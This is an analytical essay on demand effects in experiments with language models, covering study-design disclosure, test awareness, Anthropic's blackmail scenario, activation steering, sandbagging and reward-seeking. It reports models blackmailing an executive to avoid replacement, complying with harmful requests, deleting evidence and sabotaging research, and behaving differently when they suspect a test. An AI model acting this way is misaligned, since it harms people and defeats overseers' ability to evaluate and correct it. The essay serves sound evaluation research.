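Their solution is to disclose the design to the model. They revised the prompt to include the fact that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the prediction error for every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. The reductions ranged from 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted probability of buying fell from 0.532 to 0.397. The original error was worse than that of always predicting 50%, which would be at most 0.5.

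Disclosing the experiment's design still helped after the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on human answers and tested it on product types it hadn't seen. The error was 0.134 when both the training and test prompts hid the design and 0.113 when both disclosed it. When the training data also included Amazon records that were irrelevant to the experiment, the gap widened, with an error of 0.233 when the design was hidden and 0.120 when it was disclosed.

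However, the revised prompt also changed the model's role, from a customer in the blinded prompt to an expert in predicting customer behaviour. The model might predict demand better as an expert even without knowing about the randomisation. Testing a customer prompt that discloses the design and an expert prompt that doesn't would show how much each change contributes.

The disclosure also made the hypothesis easier to guess. Gui and Toubia didn't state an expected result, but a model told that a study varies prices at random can easily infer that the study is about demand and that people should buy less as prices rise. Real customers did buy less, so a model that gave the expected result would have looked more accurate. Researchers could rule this out by disclosing the design of a study in which people didn't behave as predicted.

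### Telling a model what result to expect

Telling randomly chosen human participants the hypothesis had little or no detectable effect on their behaviour in the experiments by Mummolo and Peterson and in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. The closest equivalent experiment with language models uses them as analysts instead of participants.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked three commercial AI agents to decide whether a signal could predict investment returns. Each agent analysed the same 160 datasets under three sets of instructions. One was neutral, one added that prior research indicated a genuine signal, and one added that timing the market was very unlikely to work. The true share of the variation in returns that the signal explained ranged from 0% to 2%.

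The table gives the percentage of analyses that concluded there was a signal.

| Agent | Told it was unlikely | Neutral | Told it was genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

A single sentence therefore changed the rate of positive conclusions by 29 to 53 percentage points between the two extremes. The optimistic sentence also produced more positive conclusions when there was no signal. Some runs exploited how the researchers had built the datasets, but the effect stayed in the same direction when they recoded those runs in the way least favourable to it.

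This experiment used opposing statements, as an ideal test would, and kept the data the same. But the statements also gave the agents evidence about the world, which a good analyst should take into account. Suppose a dataset is twice as likely to occur if the signal is real. An analyst who starts out 30% confident that the signal is real should end up about 46% confident, and one who starts at 60% should end at 75%. They would reach different conclusions from identical data without trying to please anybody. For the same reason, an analyst who trusted the optimistic statement would report more signals where none existed.

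To measure a demand effect, the sentence would have to describe the researcher's expectation without giving a reason to think it is correct. For instance, the instructions could state that the person running the test predicts a positive result but hasn't seen the data and knows nothing about the subject. An agent that still reported more signals would be responding to the researcher's expectation rather than to evidence about the market.

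## How models behave when they suspect a safety test

Researchers who run safety tests often predict misconduct but hope not to see it, so a model that suspects a test and tries to satisfy them could either misbehave as they predict or behave well as they hope. Claude models have mostly behaved better when they suspected a test. But some other models complied with harmful requests more often when researchers strengthened the models' internal signal of being tested.

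### What each motive predicts

A model that suspects a safety test may change its behaviour for several reasons, so the change alone doesn't reveal its motive. It may be trying to please the researcher, it may infer that nobody can get hurt in an invented situation, or the suspicion may trigger rules it learned in training.

| What a suspicious model does | Effect of suspicion on misconduct |
|---|---|
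| Produces the expected outcome | Rises |
| Shows the approved conduct | Falls |
| Assumes that the harm isn't real | Rises |
| Remembers its rules | Falls |

A model that misbehaves less when it suspects a test is probably not trying to produce the result the researchers expect. One that misbehaves more may be trying to produce that result, or it may think the harm is imaginary.

The table assumes that the model knows which behaviour the researcher would approve of. But a model asked to forge a document might think the test measures skill, and forge it well because it believes the researcher would approve.

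### The blackmail experiments

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, 16 models from several developers played "Alex", an AI system that oversees a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, Alex learns that Kyle Johnson, an executive, plans to replace it later that day and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 86 of 100 runs, and in 96 when the company's plans also conflicted with a goal in Alex's instructions.

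The expected outcome is fairly easy to guess. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more often, and wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid replacement. It accepts that putting the important facts side by side may have encouraged models to use all of them. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the models' self-preservation depended on one line of the prompt, which mentioned the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. However, the affair wasn't enough of a hint by itself, since no model resorted to blackmail when Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals.

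In a further experiment, Anthropic added text to the prompt instructing Claude Opus 4 to consider, before proceeding, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Anthropic ran this version 500 times.

| What the model concluded | Runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 107 | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 324 | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 69 | Not reported |

Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far less often when it thought it was in a test, whereas a model acting to produce the expected outcome should have done so more often.

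But this is a correlation within runs of the same prompt. Anthropic didn't choose in which runs the model would treat the situation as real, so whatever led the model to that conclusion may also have led it to blackmail. Suppose, for example, that the model becomes absorbed in the story in a quarter of runs and stays detached in the rest. When absorbed, it calls the situation real 80% of the time and blackmails 60% of the time. When detached, it does each 5% of the time. Suppose also that within each kind of run, the model's conclusion doesn't affect whether it blackmails. The blackmail rate would still be 51% among runs where the model called the situation real and 9% among the others, which is close to what Anthropic found.

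Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. A model that would refuse anyway might cite a suspected test as a convenient reason.

The notice, which raised the possibility of a test, was itself a crude experimental manipulation, and it greatly reduced blackmail. The three groups in the table give an overall blackmail rate between 16% and 30%, where the upper figure assumes that every run without a conclusion ended in blackmail. Without the notice, the rate was 86% or 96%, depending on which version Anthropic used. For comparison, an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the rate from 96% to 37%.

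The blackmail rate was also much lower than usual in runs where the model called the situation real. Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a situation is real unless something prompts them to ask. This doesn't fully explain the lower rate, because models that concluded the situation was real should have blackmailed at the usual rate. Mentioning an evaluation, or making the model stop and think about its situation, may reduce blackmail whatever the model concludes.

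This comparison would be hard to repeat on newer Claude models because, according to the passage Willison quotes, blackmail was among the scenarios that Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised as tests.

### Strengthening and weakening the signal

Researchers can test whether suspicion causes a change in behaviour, rather than just occurring alongside it, by changing the model's activations. They find a pattern in the activations that accompanies remarks about being tested, then strengthen or weaken it while keeping the prompt the same. Because they choose which runs to change, any difference in behaviour must come from the intervention. The cause still may not be suspicion, since the pattern could also represent other things.

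In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript for Stanford University and for "Test University", and tested three open models on them. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model carried out.

| Model | Institution | Signal weakened | Unchanged | Signal strengthened |
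|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 28.8 | 36.2 | 56.3 |
| | Invented | 53.0 | 69.7 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 | Real | 41.8 | 20.1 | 22.2 |
| | Invented | 68.0 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 9.4 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| | Invented | 15.4 | 20.8 | 40.2 |

Strengthening the signal raised the share of harmful requests that QwQ and Distill-Qwen carried out by 15 to 20 percentage points. It had little effect on Qwen3. With 150 requests, changes of up to about 5 points could easily be chance. Weakening the signal made QwQ more cautious but roughly doubled Qwen3's compliance.

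Qwen3's compliance rose slightly when the signal was strengthened, which is puzzling because the model should have become more cautious if suspicion normally restrains it. The signal may already have been having its full effect, or weakening it may have damaged the model's ability to refuse. A random change of the same size would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the main results don't include one.

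Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a model that suspects a test may try to please the examiner or ignore the consequences. Their method can't separate the two, because it also changed how often the models called a scenario unreal. For QwQ, that rate rose from 32% to 71% when they strengthened the signal. Suspecting a test and thinking the scenario is unreal can have opposite effects. In one reasoning passage, a model considered that the user might be testing its compliance and decided to "stay firm and refuse". In another, it reasoned that because the blog in the request was fake, it was "safe to create it in the scenario".

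The unmodified models also complied much more often when the institution was invented, which fits the idea that their compliance depended on the consequences. But forging a transcript for a university that doesn't exist is less harmful, so a model could make this distinction without suspecting a test.

Abdelnabi and Salem's measure of compliance may exaggerate the harm. They counted a request as carried out if the model put anything in the field for the forged content. In one of their examples, Qwen3 wrote a fake celebrity endorsement but added that it was fictional and for educational purposes.

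Their results also show that a correlation between suspicion and caution can be misleading. Strengthening the signal made QwQ less cautious, even though the unmodified model was more cautious when it mentioned a test. On a separate set of harmful requests, it complied in 16% of the cases where its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% of those where it didn't. The researchers think the requests that aroused no suspicion were simply less harmful. The blackmail runs all used the same prompt, so they don't have this problem, but they could have a similar one.

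Changing how often a model mentions tests doesn't always change how it behaves. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, strengthening the signal raised the share of QwQ's responses that mentioned a test from 23% to 55%, and weakening it reduced the share to zero. But the number of harmful requests the models carried out didn't change significantly. The researchers suspect that their grader may have missed partial compliance in long answers.

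In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) told a Llama model to underperform on an exam about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Changing internal features related to testing and deception recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy. But changing a feature related to Japanese emoticons recovered about a fifth, so disturbing the model may be enough to disrupt an instruction. A short addition to the prompt about being in deployment recovered 83%.

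### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes similar experiments that do include random changes. Anthropic weakened several internal patterns related to testing or fakery, one at a time, and ran the model on three sets of scenarios. The first set tempts the model to do things such as delete evidence of its own wrongdoing.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misconduct, unchanged | Misconduct, signal weakened | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
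|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the pattern | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Weakening ten random patterns by the same amount produced no misconduct in the temptation scenarios, so the effect there didn't come just from disturbing the model. Suspicion seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 behave better in at least some scenarios.

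Suspicion may explain much of the improvement over Claude Sonnet 4 on the temptations, where the most effective change closed about three-quarters of the gap between the two models. It seems to explain little of the improvement on research sabotage. Both estimates are rough. Picking the most effective of many patterns exaggerates the effect of suspicion, but the model may have kept some suspicion, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

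In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had been sharing its company's techniques with students and could delete the files before a compliance scan. It normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When researchers weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model had been suspicious without mentioning it. But the altered model didn't discuss the deletion, so the change may instead have made it think less carefully.

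Anthropic also checked whether the signal predicts misconduct without any intervention. It used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version mentioned a test so often that too few other runs remained. Even in runs with no mention of a test, a stronger signal was weakly correlated with better behaviour. The earlier version was also more sensitive to the interventions. On the temptations, it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, so later training seems to have improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on suspicion.

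Opinions differ on how these results apply to the finished model. Transformer writes that Sonnet 4.5 has apparently learned to recognise a set-up and avoid behaviour that safety researchers dislike. Anthropic points out that the effect doesn't require strategic deception, since suspicion might remind the model of its ethical principles. Apollo, which tested the model before its release, couldn't rule out that suspicion partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, doubts that suspicion is the main explanation, because the model also improved in situations that could easily occur in real use and gave it no way to know it was being tested.

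Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's greater awareness of tests had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

### Making the test more realistic

Souly and colleagues at AISI made the tests harder to recognise, without changing the models. They extended Petri, an automated testing tool, to imitate an AI company's coding assistant more convincingly. In sabotage scenarios, every model mentioned a test or a manipulation attempt less often than with the original Petri.

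The models still didn't sabotage the research. A grader flagged a few runs, but people who read a sample of the flagged runs judged every one in the sample to be a false alarm. This is mild evidence that suspicion wasn't the only thing keeping the models honest. The evidence would be stronger if the models had stopped suspecting a test, but they could still identify the sabotage scenarios when asked.

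UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes suspicion caused by an artificial environment from suspicion caused by the task. The new tool reduced the first kind, but a request to change another model's values can seem suspicious however realistic the software looks. Souly and colleagues argue that the second kind matters less if models face the same tasks in real use, because they will be just as suspicious there. A model that behaves well only because its task seems too sensitive to be real might therefore behave equally well in deployment.

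The models' refusals of some research tasks didn't closely follow their suspicion of being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview became more suspicious when the research threatened to replace it, but removing the threat made no overall difference to refusals. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test about 10 percentage points more often, but its refusal rate barely changed. However, reasoning also produces more text in which a grader can find a mention.

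In later tests, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage by Claude models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It also tested whether the models would continue sabotage attempts. Mythos Preview actively continued them in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

In an August 2026 study, Heidari and colleagues measured whether open models' activations separate tests from ordinary conversations, whether the models mention being tested, and whether strengthening the internal signal changes what they write. The table summarises the results.

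| What they measured | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal separation of tests from conversations (AUROC) | Six | Above 0.7 in all six at the best layer |
| Responses with any sign of awareness | Six | 0.17% to 6.10% |
| Largest rise in the average score for mentions (on the scale from 0 to 3) after strengthening the signal | Four | About 0.2 for Olmo3-32B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B; irregular for Qwen3-32B |

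All six models therefore contain some information about whether they are in a test, but their responses rarely mention being tested. This signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test, yet strengthening it increased the mentions. These findings are compatible because a signal too weak to affect most answers can still affect them once researchers amplify it.

The distinction was already present in the Olmo models before instruction training, but they hardly ever mentioned it. After the first stage of that training, signs of awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% of responses in the smaller Olmo model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. The version of the larger model trained to reason reached 6.1%. Some of this rise may therefore come from a growing tendency to comment on the prompt rather than from better recognition.

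Weakening the signal didn't reliably reduce the scores, but they were already close to zero. Strong changes also made some models, especially Qwen3-32B, produce empty or garbled answers.

All these effects concern what the models say about tests. Heidari and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from a benchmark that pressures models to assert things they don't believe, but they didn't score whether the models lied, so their experiment can't show whether the signal made the models more or less honest. A change in what a model says about tests doesn't necessarily come with a change in behavior. On HarmBench, QwQ's talk about tests changed a great deal without a significant change in compliance.

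### Which expectation suspicious models seem to serve

If Claude models try to meet an expectation when they suspect a safety test, it seems to be the expectation that they behave well. Anthropic designed the blackmail scenario to elicit misconduct, but models misbehaved much less often in runs where they called it a test. Weakening the signal in Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested either increased misconduct or left it at zero.

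QwQ and Distill-Qwen are the best candidates for models that produce the expected outcome, because a stronger signal made them carry out more harmful requests. But they may just have thought the harm was imaginary, and nobody asked them what they believed the researchers expected.

During automated audits, Anthropic weakened Sonnet 4.5's internal signal that it was being tested. The model became more likely to go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, though it rarely pursued harmful aims of its own. The auditing model had designed those scenarios to elicit misbehaviour, so Sonnet 4.5 came closer to the expected outcome when it was less suspicious. A demand effect based on recognising the test would have the opposite result.

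A model can recognise a safety test without knowing its hypothesis, or even which behaviour the researchers are measuring. It could do well in most safety tests just by being cautious whenever it suspects one. But caution can be the wrong response, for example if it leads the model to refuse legitimate safety research.

The experiments on internal signals changed how strongly a model registered a test, but not what it inferred about the test's purpose. To find out whether a model does what researchers predict or what they approve of, researchers could tell it that it is being tested and randomly vary two further sentences, one stating whether they predict misconduct and the other whether they would approve of it. The model's behaviour would change with the stated prediction if it does what they predict, and with the stated approval if it does what they approve of. A model that is merely cautious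 in tests would behave the same way in all four versions.

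## Whether meeting an expectation requires inferring it

A language model can do what a researcher expects without working out what that is. The researcher who writes a test scenario and the model that reads it have both learned from many stories, so the ending the researcher has in mind may also be the most likely continuation of the text. A prompt's cues may therefore produce the expected result even in a model that can't name the study's purpose. Researchers have run few experiments that could show whether this happens, and whether to call it a demand effect is partly a matter of definition.

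### Three ways a prompt could produce the expected result

Suppose a model playing Alex in Anthropic's blackmail scenario blackmails the executive, as the researchers predicted, but would not do so in a real company. Then something about the prompt must have produced the blackmail.

One possibility is that the model explicitly infers that the researchers are looking for blackmail and then produces it. Training could encourage this, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* warns that models trained this way may learn to pursue the grader's favourable judgement instead of the intended objective. Such a model would have a reason to work out what a grader rewards.

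Another possibility is that the model is completing a narrative. The prompt describes an AI under threat that discovers a compromising secret, and in fiction such an AI would use it. The model would then continue the story that way without forming any view of the researchers.

The model may also infer what the prompt's author is after but not report it, even when asked. In that case, something in its activations reflects the author's aim and influences the answer.

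A wrong answer to "What is this study about?" is evidence only against explicit inference. Under either of the other explanations, a model can answer wrongly and still behave as predicted.

### Role play without a view of the researcher

The best-known argument for something like narrative completion is in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). Shanahan and colleagues discuss base models, which are trained only to predict text. A chatbot's hidden prompt describes a character and gives some sample dialogue, so the most likely continuation is whatever that character would say. They call this role play.

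Language models learn the roles they play from their training text. Love triangles are common in fiction, so a suitable prompt will lead a chatbot to play the rejected lover. Stories about an AI that attacks people to protect itself are also common, and Shanahan and colleagues mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina*. A model can play that AI without wanting to survive or having any theory about who wrote the prompt.

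They also think the comparison with an actor is misleading, because an actor studies one part in advance and a model doesn't commit to one. In the game of 20 questions, for example, a person picks an object at the start, but a chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers, and regenerating that reply sometimes produces a different object that fits equally well.

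Similarly, a model asked afterwards what a study was for may compose an answer that fits what it has already done. Researchers could check by regenerating the answer many times. Shanahan and colleagues propose this check for false statements, because a model that is making something up will give widely varying answers, while one with wrong information stored in its weights will repeat the same mistake. If a model behaves the same way in every run but gives a different purpose each time, its behaviour probably doesn't depend on a settled view of the purpose. Consistent answers would be harder to interpret, because the model could still have formed its view after acting.

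Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot playing twenty questions can commit itself to an object by recording it in a monologue the player can't see. A chain of thought can likewise commit a model to a reading of a study, because once the model has written that a scenario is a test, that sentence becomes part of the text it continues.

Janus, a pseudonymous writer whose ideas Shanahan and colleagues draw on, calls such models simulators. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains that a language model plays out texts according to the rules and genres of language, much as a physics simulation plays out events according to physical laws. In one of its examples, a model answered a user's question poorly, but answered the same question well when asked how a super-smart AI would answer it. The second prompt had set up a text about a clever machine.

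It is uncertain how much of this applies to current models, because Shanahan and colleagues confine their argument to base models and write that the effect of reinforcement learning on it is unclear. But they cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which some forms of training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often, so further training doesn't necessarily stop models from playing the part.

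Training can change how a model acts in a given story, though. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic refers to substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests. If the emails in those tests haven't changed, the plot alone doesn't determine what a model does. Developers may have changed the character the model plays, or the model may recognise the now-famous scenario.

### Inferring something about the author

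Predicting text well may require a model to consider the text's author, though role play doesn't. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model sometimes infers some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of its prompt's likely author, and that these inferences affect what it writes.

Andreas's simplest evidence comes from a small language model he trained on an invented encyclopedia. He generated 10,000 unsigned articles of ten statements each. Each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe. One type of author believes one set of statements, another type believes a different set, and a third believes everything in both, including the contradictions.

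The model's own articles resembled the work of individual authors. In 31% of them every statement fitted the first type, and in 33% every statement fitted the second. The rest could only have come from the type that believes everything. Andreas could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state partway through an article. When he set that state to the average for the first type, the model produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

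Radford and colleagues found a similar result with real text. They trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the model tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high value made the model write praise, and fixing it at a low value made it write complaints.

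Neither of these models could have answered a question about its authors, because neither had learned to answer questions. They show that a model can infer something about an author, and act on it, without being able to report it. But they inferred something much simpler than a research hypothesis. Andreas also stresses that the models of 2022 often lost track of their authors. In one model's text, the narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then says she always made it for them as a child.

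His argument also makes narrative completion harder to separate from inference. A base model that continues a scenario predicts what the scenario's author would write next. If the person who wrote the blackmail emails expects blackmail, they would presumably write it next, so a model could closely follow that expectation without any concept of an experiment. Instruction training should weaken this connection, because the model then writes as an assistant replying to the author rather than as the author.

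### A mixture of readings

A model that hasn't settled on one reading of a prompt may be influenced by several. This formula describes how:

P(y|x) = Σ P(h|x) P(y|x,h)

x is the prompt, y is the behaviour, and h is a reading of the situation. P(h|x) is the weight the model gives to a reading, and P(y|x,h) is the probability of the behaviour under that reading. The sum is over all readings.

In an invented example, a model reads a set of emails either as a crime story or as an exercise in routine office work.

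| Reading | Weight | Chance of blackmail under this reading | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime story | 0.4 | 90% | 36% |
| Office exercise | 0.6 | 5% | 3% |
| Both | 1.0 | – | 39% |

The model blackmails somebody in 39% of runs, although its best guess is that the prompt is an office exercise. A researcher who asks for that guess will conclude that the model didn't infer the hypothesis. But about 92% of the blackmail (36 of the 39 percentage points) comes from the other reading, which the model would not have given as its answer.

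The example also shows how a cue can work without changing the model's best guess. Suppose that before the researcher added the affair, the crime story had a weight of only 0.2. The blackmail rate would then have been 22%:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

Adding the affair raises the rate by 17 percentage points, towards the outcome the researcher expects. The model's best guess is an office exercise with or without the affair. If models work like this, cues can move a response towards an outcome the model has never identified.

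In this example h is a genre. It could also be a hypothesis, such as "the researchers want to see whether I will blackmail him", or an assumption about unstated facts, like competitors' prices in Gui and Toubia's customer simulations. The formula describes explicit inference if the readings concern what the researcher expects, and narrative completion if they concern what kind of text this is.

A crime story may also make a model more likely to act out the crime, while suspecting a test may make it less likely to. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often in runs where it concluded that it was in an evaluation, so a model that recognises a test will not necessarily finish the story.

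The formula isn't evidence for any of this, because any probability can be divided this way if the readings cover every possibility without overlapping. It becomes informative only when somebody can measure the readings without relying on the model's own description of them, as Andreas did with his encyclopedia's authors.

### Scenarios with one obvious ending

Critics of Anthropic's experiment think the scenario is more or less a prompt for blackmail. Anthropic partly agrees and calls the problem a "Chekhov's gun" effect, a term Willison highlights, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown early in a play should go off later. In this scenario, there is no reason to include an email about an affair among messages about replacing software unless somebody is going to use it.

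A story effect could also explain why the affair alone didn't lead to blackmail, since a story with a secret and no motive doesn't have an obvious ending.

The blogger Nostalgebraist went further and dismissed the scenario as obviously fake. Zvi replied that it is absurd to assume current models see through a sloppy scenario so well that the experiment is void. He added that many real events would look just as fake.

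This is a fair reply to the claim that models knowingly play along. It doesn't answer the claim that they complete a story, because a model can do that without recognizing that the prompt is part of an experiment. A convincing story may even be more likely than a clumsy one to get the expected ending.

*AM-Bench* (2026) is a set of tests for this kind of misbehaviour. Its graders assess a model's actions separately from its reasoning, and check whether the model understood the scenario and its consequences. For GPT-5.5, three versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, more misaligned responses came with partial reasoning than with full reasoning. The researchers conclude that models can misbehave without being fully aware of the situation. They also suspect that some models appear to behave well only because they don't grasp what is at stake.

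That is compatible with narrative completion, but it doesn't show that poor understanding makes misbehaviour more likely. Partial reasoning may be more common across all of these models' responses, whether or not they misbehave. The questions also concern the situation in the story, not the researchers' purpose, and a model could understand the story perfectly without knowing what the researchers expect.

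### When author and model know the same stories

A participant can meet an expectation without knowing it if the expectation and the participant's behaviour have a common cause. For example, a researcher who has seen *2001* might write a scene in which an AI learns that it will be replaced, and expect the AI to resist. A model trained on many such plots might then continue the scene by having the AI resist. The result would match the expectation because both come from the same kind of fiction.

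People can also match an expectation in this way. Orne's volunteers whose dominant hands went rigid under hypnosis needed only a belief about how hypnotised people behave. Corneille and Lush also describe a 1967 study by Daryl Bem, in which people could predict how an experiment's participants had responded just by reading its instructions and materials. The materials evidently contained enough information to suggest the result, whatever the participants were thinking.

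A match of this kind would disappear if the researcher's expectation changed. Suppose a second researcher runs the same prompt but predicts that the model will quietly do its work. The model can't read either researcher's mind, so it will blackmail the executive equally often for both. It will seem to fulfil the first researcher's expectation but not the second's.

An experimenter's expectation can change how human participants behave. Corneille and Lush describe a 2012 replication, by Doyen and colleagues, of a study in which words related to old age were supposed to make people walk more slowly. Participants walked more slowly when the experimenter expected them to slow down, and faster when the experimenter expected them to speed up. The experimenters presumably hinted at what they expected through their behavior. A researcher testing a language model can give such hints only in the text.

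### Whether this counts as a demand effect

A defender of the premise can accept all this and still object to calling the effect a demand characteristic. Orne's 1962 definition requires cues that convey the hypothesis to the subject, and nothing has conveyed a hypothesis to a model that only continues a crime story. On this view, the researcher's mistake was writing a crime story, which psychologists would call a badly designed scenario and rewrite.

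Corneille and Lush provide some support for this view. They note that many cues influence results in ways unrelated to the hypothesis. For example, people who expect payment make a decent effort because they feel they owe something in return. Corneille and Lush set such influences aside to concentrate on expectations about the hypothesis. A genre could be another influence unrelated to the hypothesis.

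Orne later moved in the other direction. The definition he published with Wayne Whitehouse in 2000 covers the cues and "mutual role expectations" in a social situation that influence what a participant does or reports. It doesn't require the participant to receive a hypothesis, and as Corneille and Lush point out, it doesn't specify how conscious the influence is. If a prompt counts as a social situation, the definition is a fairly good fit for a model that plays the role a scenario offers.

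Orne also used the idea of role play in a dispute with Stanley Milgram over Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram thought his participants believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. Orne suggested that some of them had seen through the deception and were playing a role, which occasionally included looking torn and anxious. A model, however, can play a role without detecting any deception.

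The definition of a demand effect used here leaves the question open. The affair is a cue to the study's purpose, since any careful reader can tell from it what the researchers hope to see, and the definition does not require the participant to understand the cue that way. But the affair is also part of the situation the researchers want the model to respond to. In a survey, a researcher can delete the sentence that states the hypothesis and keep the question, whereas deleting the affair would leave the model with nothing to use as blackmail.

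The main reply to the defender is that the effect makes the study less valid whatever it is called. A researcher who wants to know how often a model would blackmail people in real companies gets the wrong answer whether the model was serving the researcher's aim or finishing a story whose setup is rare in practice. The second problem can occur even when the model is bad at guessing the study's purpose.

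How much a story effect weakens a study's validity depends on what the researcher claims. Anthropic describes its work as a search for scenarios that elicit harmful behaviour in response to a harmless request. A story effect doesn't refute the claim that such scenarios exist, but it does undermine an estimate of how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, or a conclusion that the model wants to survive. Shanahan and colleagues add that role play can do real damage once a model can send email or use a bank account.

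The distinction still matters for improving a study, because hiding the study's purpose helps against explicit inference but not against the effect of the plot. To reduce that effect, researchers would have to add irrelevant emails, give Alex some dull but reasonable ways out, or place the secret where nobody has a motive to use it.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Three kinds of experiment could show which explanation is right. The table gives what each explanation predicts.

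| Situation | Explicit inference | Narrative completion | Unreported inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names the wrong aim | It serves the wrong aim | It follows the story | It serves the real aim |
| The hypothesis runs against the story | It follows the hypothesis, if it can work it out | It follows the story | It follows the hypothesis, even if it can't name it |
| The story stays the same but the author's aim is reversed | Its behaviour reverses | Its behaviour stays the same | Its behaviour reverses if the text reflects the new aim |

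#### A wrong guess

Even false expectations can affect people. In one study that Corneille and Lush cite, people who were told that some audio clips cause a pleasant tingling reported feeling it, although the clips lacked the features that are supposed to cause it.

The obvious test for language models is the wrong-label check, which Bose has proposed but not yet run. If gpt-oss-120B still conformed under the wrong label, that wouldn't prove that it had recognised Asch's experiment. The label may mainly indicate that the prompt is a psychology experiment, and the model then gives whatever response seems to fit the scene.

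Researchers could also study the wrong guesses that models have already made. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes interpreted a planted memo as a test of its loyalty to its assigned goal. If models meet expectations by explicitly inferring them, it should have held to that goal more often in those runs than in others. The comparison would show only a correlation, but it would take little work because the transcripts already exist.

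#### A hypothesis that runs against the story

A researcher could write a scenario with every element of a thriller and predict, for good reasons, that the model will ignore the secret and file the emails. The prompt would contain a clue to that prediction, such as a detailed scoring sheet for filing. If models still blackmailed someone, they would be following the plot rather than the researcher's prediction. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

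Two of the PIMMUR reproductions bear on this question but don't settle it. The agents in the network-growth simulation may never have needed the hint that the auditors removed, and those in the fake-news simulation were following an explicit order, which requires no inference.

#### The same story with the aim reversed

Reversing the author's aim is difficult with a language model because an identical prompt always gives the same distribution of answers, so researchers have to change what the model believes about the author. They could state the aim in the prompt, but OpenAI argues that this can't be a reliable measurement because models may distrust claims made there.

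OpenAI and Apollo therefore changed the model's belief through training. They wrote two matched collections of documents in the style of academic papers, news articles and textbooks. One collection implied that graders prefer a certain behaviour, and the other implied the opposite. They trained a copy of the same model on each collection, gave both copies the same task and measured how far their behaviour differed in the direction of the implied preferences. If the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what graders prefer, both copies should behave the same way.

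At least one model, gpt-oss-120b, seems to respond to a grader's supposed preference. A reader who commented on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* points out that it leaned that way even before the researchers had trained it to favour anyone. The reader thinks the method actually reveals which authority a model follows, and that this could also be the user or OpenAI's leadership. A version trained to favour the user moved towards the user's preference on all four evaluations, though not completely.

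This is the best available evidence that a model's behaviour can change with its beliefs about what somebody else wants, even when the task stays the same. However, it concerns the grader's preference, which is closer to what a researcher would approve of than to what they expect to happen. For example, a researcher who predicts that a model will resort to blackmail doesn't usually want to reward it.

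The method doesn't entirely exclude narrative completion either. A model trained on hundreds of articles in which graders reward one behaviour may produce that behaviour because it is a likely continuation of any text that resembles a graded task. Training on documents that mention the behaviour equally often, but attribute the preference to somebody unconnected with the task, would help to show whether the model is completing a narrative or responding to what it has learned about graders' preferences.

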